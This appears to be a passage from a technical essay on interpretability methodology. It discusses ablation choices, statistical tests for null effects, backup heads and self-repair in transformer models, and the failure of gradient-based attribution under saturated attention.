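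Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term intervention completeness for the assumption at stake, which is that the ablation removes all of the content the claim is about. Correct code does not guarantee this. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ablated directions that encoded some quantity and found that a newly fitted probe (a simple model trained to read the quantity from the activations) could still recover it. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

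### A score with no room to fall

GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%, so because of this floor effect, an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would find every head irrelevant to these prompts. The log-probability of the correct sum can still fall, since it averages −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.0006. Huang's figures imply that individually ablating the five heads chosen for their effect on copying lowers it by about 0.27 nats on average. Removing these heads therefore changes the model's output, although that hardly makes them arithmetic heads, since the model can't add.

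On copying, the model is near the opposite limit, with 99.5% accuracy. The correct word's average log-probability is −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44, and the answer counts as correct as long as every other word has a lower probability. An ablation could cut that probability by a third and leave every answer correct. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of the converse error, in which a score like accuracy makes one contributor among many look like the only one that matters because it happened to push the model over the threshold.

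Probabilities also have a floor. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They swapped a name in the prompt and then restored the original activation of one head at a time. The swap reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a head that works against that answer could lower it by at most another 0.03. They detected only one of two heads known to work against the original answer when they measured its probability, but detected both when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, which has no such floor.

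### Comparing a head with other heads

Huang ranked all 144 heads on the discovery prompts and selected the top five, three of them in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out prompts, their average effect was 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. Evaluating the heads on fresh prompts matters because the largest of 144 noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. Noise was low here, since the rank correlation between the two halves of the prompts was 0.974.

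To judge whether 0.412 nats is large, Huang compared it with two sets of 1,000 control draws. Each random draw takes five heads from all 144 and averages their effects. Each layer-matched draw replaces every selected head with an unselected one from the same layer, giving three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. This second control checks whether the selected heads stand out only because most of them sit early in the network, where a disturbance can spread through all later layers.

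The random draws averaged 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% of them lay between −0.033 and 0.113. The layer-matched draws averaged 0.051 and ranged from 0.001 to 0.098. No draw in either set reached 0.412. The controls also help interpret small effects. An effect of 0.03 nats from removing a head is ordinary for GPT-2 small on this task, but the head may still be doing something.

The evidence that the five heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on sums by 0.139 nats, and about 8% of the random draws matched or exceeded this difference (p = 0.078). When Huang reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the corresponding difference was clear (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that neither a positive nor a null result from ablating one head is "self-certifying". Either result requires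 verifying what the code removes, using a continuous score away from its limits, and comparing against matched controls on held-out data. Even after these checks, a null result could still mean that other heads compensated for the loss.

Huang also acknowledges that an output of exactly zero is something the model never met in training, and did not try other replacement values.

### What to put in the head's place

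*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on input x into μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference dataset and δ(x) is the deviation from that average at x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

**Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero, which shows what the model would do if the head contributed nothing. It needs no dataset, so it applies directly to a single input. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If later layers rely on μ, removing it does damage even when the head carries no information about the input, as happened with Yavuz's neurons. Zero ablation can also hide an effect when the head's real output is already close to zero.

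How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammar. Their effects had correlations of 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations are close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found little difference between the methods in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for mathematical word problems lowered performance by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6%. Since Huang's heads are in GPT-2, mean ablation might well have ranked them differently.

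Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, μ, to test whether the output's variation across inputs matters. It can't reveal dependence on the constant part of the output, and it has almost no effect on an input where the output is already near μ. It can also create an effect, because the head may never produce the average value. Suppose a component A equals 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network computes y = A². Then y is 1 whichever value A takes. But the mean of A is 0, so mean ablation changes y from 1 to 0 on every input.

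**A value from another input.** If A is replaced with a value it actually takes, 1 or −1, y stays at 1 and the false effect disappears. This kind of replacement tests whether the output would change if the head behaved as it does on the other input. It misses the effect of whatever the two inputs have in common, and it can create an effect by supplying wrong information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call supplying wrong information spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the actual input. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If it lost that information, it should give each label a probability of one half, but when given the component's value from the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong label.

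Patching a component can therefore change the answer when removing it does not, and vice versa. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which patching any one of several components reverses the decision, but removing any one of them does not. In a simple case, a network answers "yes" when the sum of two component outputs, A + B, is positive, with A = B = 1 on this input and A = B = −2 on another. Patching in A's value from the other input gives −2 + 1 = −1, which reverses the answer, while zeroing A gives 0 + 1 = 1, which leaves the answer unchanged.

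The researcher can pick the other input by hand, in which case the result applies to that pair of inputs, or draw it at random from a dataset. A random draw disturbs the network more than the mean does. If the head's output has variance σ², replacing it with the mean produces an average squared change of σ², and replacing it with an independent draw produces 2σ², so the typical change is √2 times larger.

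**An optimised constant.** Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform a task without the component, given the most favourable constant in its place. That constant is

a\* = argminₐ E[ L(M(X; A ← a), M(X)) ],

where M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X; A ← a) is its output with component A set to a, and L measures the difference between them. E is the average over inputs from a dataset. The average difference that remains at a\* is the component's importance. For language models, they measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

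No replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller average difference than the optimised constant. A random replacement gives an average of the results for individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. Zero, the mean and a random draw from another input are all independent of the input. Any damage they do beyond that of the optimised constant must come from spoofing, because the constant provides no more information about the input than they do. When GPT-2 small completed sentences with names, the optimised effect of the median component was 11.1% of the effect from zeroing, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from a random draw. For a typical component in that experiment, most of the damage measured with these three replacements therefore came from the inserted value.

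Replacing a component's output with an optimised constant still misses some kinds of involvement. If the component always outputs the same indispensable number, a\* equals that number and the component's measured importance is zero. Li and Janson would accept this, since they treat a near-zero result as evidence that the component provides no relevant information for the task. Such a result doesn't show that the model could do without the component's output.

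A bigger problem for claims about one input is that the method only works over a dataset. If the dataset contained a single input, the best constant would be the component's real value on that input, and every component would have an importance of zero. An average over many inputs does limit how many of them can have a large divergence, because Kullback-Leibler divergences are never negative and so cannot cancel. The average importance across components in Li and Janson's experiment was 0.0035. If more than 3.5% of prompts had a divergence of 0.1 or more, the average would be higher than that. So for a component at that level, at most 3.5% of prompts can have such a divergence, but the prompt in question could be one of them.

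The mean and random draws also depend on a dataset, but in a different way. Once the researcher has computed the mean, they can substitute it for the head's output on one input and measure the change. The result is about that input, but a different reference dataset could have given a different mean and a different result.

### Failing to find an effect and showing that it is small

With one input and one replacement value, the network gives the same output every time, so the researcher can compare the effect directly with a tolerance. Statistical uncertainty arises when the claim covers more inputs or replacement values than the researcher tested.

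Suppose a researcher ablates a head on 100 prompts, and the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 0.02 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or −0.019 to 0.059. The interval includes zero, so the researcher has not detected an effect. It also includes 0.05, so if they had decided beforehand that a fall of 0.05 nats would matter, they have not ruled out a fall that large.

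The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least 0.05 in either direction, rather than zero. The test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The table varies the number of prompts and keeps the average and standard deviation fixed.

| Prompts | 95% interval (nats) | Effect detected? | 90% interval (nats) | Shown to be within ±0.05? |
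|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.058 to 0.098 | No | −0.046 to 0.086 | No |
| 100 | −0.019 to 0.059 | No | −0.013 to 0.053 | No |
| 900 | 0.007 to 0.033 | Yes | 0.009 to 0.031 | Yes |

With 900 prompts, the researcher can detect the head's effect and show that it is too small to matter. The researcher would report both smaller experiments in a paper as null results, but neither supports the claim that the head is unused.

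*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computations, had the opposite problem. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant. The paper therefore reports the tightest tolerance its data support, the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. In the example above, that would be 0.053 nats for 100 prompts and 0.031 for 900. Using this formula removes the temptation to choose a tolerance after seeing the results, but readers still have to judge whether the tolerance is small enough for their purpose.

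*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) derives bounds that do not assume a normal distribution. For any score between 0 and 1, averaged over n randomly drawn inputs, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating the true average to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires 738 inputs. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small has more chances of being misled. The simplest correction divides δ by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 inputs.

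These figures hold only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that stay valid when the researcher checks results as they arrive and uses them to decide when to stop, and a variant that narrows when the scores vary little. In one test on GPT-2 small, the variant needed 102 samples to show that a circuit of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the normal behaviour, while the simpler intervals needed 1,875. The same procedure can certify that an effect is below a limit, but the recovery score in that test counts any negative effect as zero, so a claim of no effect needs a score that registers changes in both directions.

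Behavioural coverage is the share of inputs on which removing the head changes the output by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose none of 300 randomly chosen prompts shows a change that large. If the true share were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%.

### Controls matched for size

Huang's controls compare a head with other heads, while *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares an ablation with a different disturbance of the same component. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control shuffles the entries of x̄ − x and adds them at the same place, so the disturbance has the same size but no longer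 corresponds to what the block computed.

Ablating one attention block in the smallest model lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. A shuffled disturbance of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. The drop from ablation is therefore no evidence that the block's computation mattered, although the block would rank as the most important in a standard analysis.

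Kousar and Zia then tested whether real and shuffled damage were equivalent, using a tolerance of ±0.10 points that they had set before the main runs. The average difference over the 12 blocks had a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside that tolerance. They also ran the test on two other image classifiers as a positive control, because a null result might otherwise only mean that the test couldn't detect a difference. In one of these classifiers, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one.

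Even so, their null result is narrower than it may look. In one of the comparison models, differences for single blocks reached 1.25 points but had opposite signs, so the average over blocks was only 0.07. A fixed tolerance is also easy to meet in a model like MambaVision, where the average loss from removing a block is only 0.34 points. Testing blocks one at a time also missed most of their joint contribution. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual losses.

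### A bound for one input

Asiaee's intervals apply to whatever population the researcher declares, which can be a single input combined with many replacement values. If 300 values of a head, drawn from other inputs, all keep the output on this prompt within the tolerance, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the values from that source would move it outside the tolerance. An average over prompts can't support this kind of claim about a single run, but the claim still depends on where the replacement values came from.

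Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sampling with a proof. They call a circuit patching-robust on an input if the output stays within a tolerance δ of the normal output whichever input in a specified continuous region supplies the values for the components outside the circuit. Verification software can prove this for small image classifiers, so the result covers every replacement value in that range, including untested ones. But all the replacement values in a given check come from the same alternative input. If A and B are equal on every input in the cancelling network y = 1 + A − B, replacing both leaves y at 1, so a circuit that leaves out both passes, though the any-combination test would still count A and B as used.

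## Backup heads and self-repair: when removal understates involvement

Even a correctly coded ablation can show almost no effect when other parts of the network make up for the loss. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

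### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and three name movers near the end of the network copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong.

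When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation, the score fell by only 5%, far less than we would expect if those heads supplied the answer. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output, found that other heads had replaced the name movers, and called the eight strongest the backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a similar result on their own prompts, where removing the name movers lowered the score by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

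This looks like preemption, with the three removed heads in the role of Suzy's rock and the eight backup heads in the role of Billy's. But Billy's rock never touches the bottle, whereas several backup heads were already doing something before the removal. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied "John".

Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues require more of a circuit than reproducing the model's score. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the circuit without K must also score about the same as the whole model without K. A circuit that leaves out the backups fails this test when K is the set of name movers, because removing them breaks the circuit but not the model. There are too many subsets to check them all, but a greedy search found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, so the 26-head circuit is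 incomplete even with the backups included.

Each head in the circuit is also tested to check that it is not superfluous. A head passes if it affects the score after some other set of heads has been removed. The backup heads pass, so a head's inclusion in a published circuit does not show that it contributed to the answer in a normal run.

### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output by adding to the residual stream, and also by changing what later components compute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these influences using standard definitions from causal inference. Let y be the logit of the token of interest, a the component's value, r its replacement value, and M all the other components, with values M(x) in the normal run. Then

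total effect = y(x; a ← r) − y(x)

direct effect = y(x; a ← r, M ← M(x)) − y(x).

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of removing a component. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter holds every other component at its normal value so that none can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, so removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

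Two different arrangements can produce the same numbers. Let y = A + B, where A = 1 in the normal run and B is a later component that responds to A. In the table, the experimenter sets A to zero.

| Later component | B, normal run | y, normal run | B, after removal | y, after removal | Direct effect of removing A | Total effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: B = 0.7 × (1 − A) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |
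| Eraser: B = −0.7 × A | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

Self-repair is 0.7 in both rows. The backup does nothing until A is removed, while the eraser reduces A's effect during the normal run and stops when A is removed. Ablating only A and measuring the output cannot distinguish the two networks. Removing B from the normal run would distinguish them, because it changes nothing in the backup network and raises y by 0.7 in the eraser network.

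### Two studies of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked highest. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that some late MLP layers lower the top token's logit, but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is removed.

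In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their balance changed with depth. When the 23rd of 32 layers was removed, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped erasing, and its size closely followed the removed layer's direct effect (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). So even in the study that popularized the Hydra image, much of the repair looked more like reduced erasure than like backup heads taking over.

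Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since Chinchilla 7B repairs itself despite being trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but did not test this.

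Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, in models that included Pythia-1B, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model. For many heads in later layers, the models partly compensated for the loss on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for one head, and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

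One cause they identified involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller factor S′ scales up everything that is left. When nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (direct effect).

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. They also warn that zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly.

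A small number of neurons in the last MLP layer also cause self-repair by behaving like the eraser. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the residual stream still indicates that the name is needed, and a later head supplies it. This explanation fits their observation that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text. However, some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to be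 repaired, which is evidence against it.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does have a common explanation: the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the removed signal in the normal run, and the ablation merely changes that signal. A single ablation cannot show this, because it compares only two values of the removed component. The paper therefore varies the value in steps.

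Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. For a component with value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the component to a value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose is 1 at the component's normal value, −1 at its value on the partner, and 0 halfway between, where the component no longer favours either answer.

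Every ordinary ablation has a dose too, though the experimenter rarely knows it. If a component is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting the component to zero gives λ = −2, which goes beyond removing the signal and pushes the component past its value on the false statement. If the two values are 2.2 and 1.8 instead, setting it to zero gives λ = −10. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on pairs with a small contrast, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in the data. Using the value from a random statement usually gives a dose near 1 if that statement was true and near −1 if it was false. Two studies that report removing the same component may therefore have used quite different doses.

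Ahmad and colleagues first located the components that carry the verdict, which they call the core. In the instruction-tuned models they studied, the core is one MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's margin for the right answer.

Next they selected other components from the weights alone, choosing those whose output raises or lowers the scores of words like "true", "wrong" and "fake". Most are single MLP neurons. To measure what a component contributes at a given dose, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution approximately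 follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its sensitivity to the core's signal. In the normal run λ = 1, so the contribution is own + γ. Neutralising the core changes the contribution by −γ. If γ is negative, the contribution rises, which would be recorded as compensation in an ablation study. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

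One neuron in Qwen has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the normal run, −1.79 with the core neutral and −0.63 with the core reversed. (The measured averages in the normal and reversed runs were about −2.9 and −0.5.) The neuron opposes the right answer at all three doses, but less strongly when the core is neutralised and less still when it is reversed. The rise of 1.16 when the core is neutralised can therefore look like help from a backup, even though the neuron's contribution is still negative.

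Of the 81 selected components that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero.

| Model | Neurons in core | Share of margin due to core | Reliable slopes | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
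| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The last column shows how well lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues measured afterwards. The response at these intermediate doses is gradual, whereas a backup that switched on only once the core had largely failed would stay flat over part of the range and then rise. The response may not be exactly linear, because a curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably better than the line did. But allowing for the curve barely changes the estimate of γ, which the argument depends on.

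Some evidence also suggests that the slopes reflect how the model is built. Components tend to have larger slopes when the core's output aligns more closely with the weights they use to read the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This alignment predicts the size of a component's contribution in the normal run about equally well, so Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that γ by itself can be read from the weights.

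### The name-completion circuit on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small. They took two of the three name movers as the core and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven are backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope, −0.89, belongs to one of the negative name movers. Earlier research had shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are gone. So much of the repair in the best-known example of backup heads may come from a head that nobody had classed as a backup.

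The seventh head is the remaining name mover, and its slope is also negative. The backups supposedly stand in for the name movers, but this one also contributes more when the other two are suppressed.

Two of the three heads that did not fit are backups whose slopes were too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The other is the second negative name mover, whose response was curved. That response straightened when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the first negative name mover along with the core, which suggests that the second had been reacting to the first.

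This evidence is more limited than the evidence from the larger models because it comes from ten heads on one task. When Ahmad and colleagues left the normal run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head that the core cannot influence appeared to have a reliable slope.

This account has limits that affect what one can conclude about backups. Ahmad and colleagues studied two narrow tasks, each at a single answer token, and did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's measurements on ordinary text. They chose components in the larger models for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. The linear fit fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off and many real ablations fall. The experiments also moved the core in opposite directions on the two partner statements, while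 zero ablation gives it the same value on both, so extending the line to ordinary ablations requires a further assumption of linearity. Finally, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may be truly silent until an ablation activates them, and their results do not rule this out.

### Was the original component used?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. For the name movers, the answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. A 5% drop supports the claim that the model could have produced "Mary" almost as confidently without them, but it doesn't show that they were uninvolved on a normal run, when they were copying the name to the output.

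McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation may help here. To measure a component's direct effect, we change that component while holding all others at their actual values, which is a special case of Halpern's second condition for actual causation. A component with a non-zero direct effect on a logit is therefore an actual cause of that logit's value, even if the network would have fully compensated for the component's removal.

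A component with no direct effect can still be involved, because many components work only through others. The heads that detect the repeated name influence where later heads attend, and McGrath and colleagues found that early layers generally have large total effects but almost no direct effect. A researcher who found no direct effect would still have to test the indirect routes, freezing only the suspected backups.

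Direct effects can also overstate a component's involvement. Suppose the eraser were perfect, so that B = −A and y is always zero. Removing A while holding B at −1 lowers y to −1, so A counts as a cause even though B always cancels its contribution to the output. The train switch example raises the same problem. We can say that A was active and that B cancelled its effect, but calling A either "used" or "unused" seems misleading.

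### Was the backup used?

A negative slope does not show whether a backup contributed to the normal run. If the dose is the value of A (1 or 0), the backup in the table above has own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7, while the eraser has own = 0 and γ = −0.7. Both are counterweights, but their contributions to the normal run, own + γ, are 0 and −0.7 respectively.

Real counterweights vary in the same way. The Qwen neuron strongly opposed the right answer in the normal run. Two counterweights in Mistral supported it, with fitted contributions of 0.302 − 0.083 = 0.219 and 0.251 − 0.048 = 0.203. A third Mistral counterweight has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, for a fitted contribution of 0.002. Ahmad and colleagues' statement that compensating components already oppose the core is correct about how those components respond to the core's signal, but it does not mean that each one opposed the model's answer.

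Calling the Qwen neuron "unused" is wrong, although a researcher looking only for components that support the answer might well dismiss it. The word is defensible for the third Mistral component, since replacing its value in the normal run barely affects the verdict. But that effect is near zero because the core's influence and influences from elsewhere balance, and it would not stay near zero if the core changed.

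By the single-removal test, a completely silent backup is unused on the run in question, and it is not an actual cause either. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that never matters. The two differ only after the main components are removed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find a related problem in the GPT-2 circuit, where patching either misses components whose importance depends on the state of others or overstates their importance.

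Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A perfect ranking of backups above other heads would score 1 and a random one 0.5. Theirs scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth is specific to losing the name movers. They also removed the name movers while holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, and the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply. This is the experiment Halpern's definition requires, and it shows that the name movers mattered and that compensation by the highest-ranked heads had masked their importance.

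The any-combination test gives a less specific answer. With a complete backup, as with the redundant network, it lets a researcher discard either component but not both, so it doesn't identify which one performed the computation on this input.

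## Saturated attention: when a zero gradient hides an effect

Finding a backup takes at least two rounds of ablation, and in a large model even one round can be impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats a neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion of them in one run of Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers who want to cover every component of a large model therefore often estimate the effects from gradients instead of measuring them. This works well for many components, but the estimate can be close to zero for a component whose replacement would completely change what the model does.

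### One backward pass for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes applying the linear estimate introduced earlier to patching. If a component has the value a on the prompt in question and a′ on a contrasting prompt, then

estimated effect of patching in a′ = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a.

For a component with several numbers, one adds up this product over all of them. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component in the network, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. Nanda calculates that patching every attention head at every position individually would take about 30,000 times as much computation for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

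He recommends the method for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis. In exploration, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. The researcher can patch the flagged components and discard the false alarms, but nobody goes back to check the components with estimates near zero. A claim that a component was unused depends on those unchecked estimates.

### Two positions and a softmax

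An attention head gives each position in the text a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes information from each position in proportion to its weight. With two positions whose scores are s and 0, the weight on the first is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + 1),

and the slope of w with respect to s is w(1 − w).

| Score s | Weight w | Slope |
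|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.0066 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.000045 |

Suppose s is 10 on this prompt and −10 on the contrasting one. Attribution patching predicts that the weight will change by −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. The weight actually falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of nearly −1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100. Three quarters of the fall happens between s = 2 and s = −2, and the slope at 10 gives almost no information about that range. Starting from the other prompt would not help, because the slope at −10 is just as small.

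The score is saturated, meaning that the function is flat near the score's present value, although a large change would matter. With any ordinary tolerance, the gradient test classifies the score as unused. Setting the score to zero halves the weight, so the single-removal test classifies the score as used if the output depends on the weight. Nanda mentions other places where saturation can occur, such as the log-probability of a token to which the model already assigns a probability close to 1.

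The linear estimate can also be far too large. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the estimated increase in the weight from raising the score by 10 is 2.5. The weight can't exceed 1, and the true increase is just under 0.5.

### Zero gradients with other causes

Flat softmax is not the only reason for a near-zero gradient on an attention score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can almost vanish even when the output depends strongly on the attention weights. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the output with respect to the weight on position j. The derivative with respect to that position's score is then

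∂y/∂sⱼ = wⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ wₖgₖ).

The sum is the average of the g's, weighted by attention. If the head attends to several positions that carry the same information, each gⱼ is close to the average, so the difference is close to zero.

For example, suppose three positions have scores 10, 10 and 0, and the output is 4 times the combined weight on the first two. The output is almost exactly 4. Lowering the first score by 20 moves its weight to the second position, and the output stays near 4. Lowering both scores by 20 moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops almost to zero. Because the first two positions are redundant, the near-zero gradient matches the effect of patching either score alone. A better estimate of single patches would not reveal the dependence, which appears only when both scores change together.

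The choice of output measure can also cause zero gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching fails if one measures effects by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's normal output. That divergence is at its minimum on the normal run, so its derivative with respect to every component is zero, and the gradient test classes the entire network as unused on every input.

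Syed and colleagues used other measures and found only a weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27) in a small model that completes Python documentation. They concluded that the estimates were typically about twice the measured effects. Yet ranking the connections between components by their estimates recovered previously published circuits better overall than an established method based on actual patching. The estimates therefore seem good enough for ranking, at least when judged against circuits found by humans.

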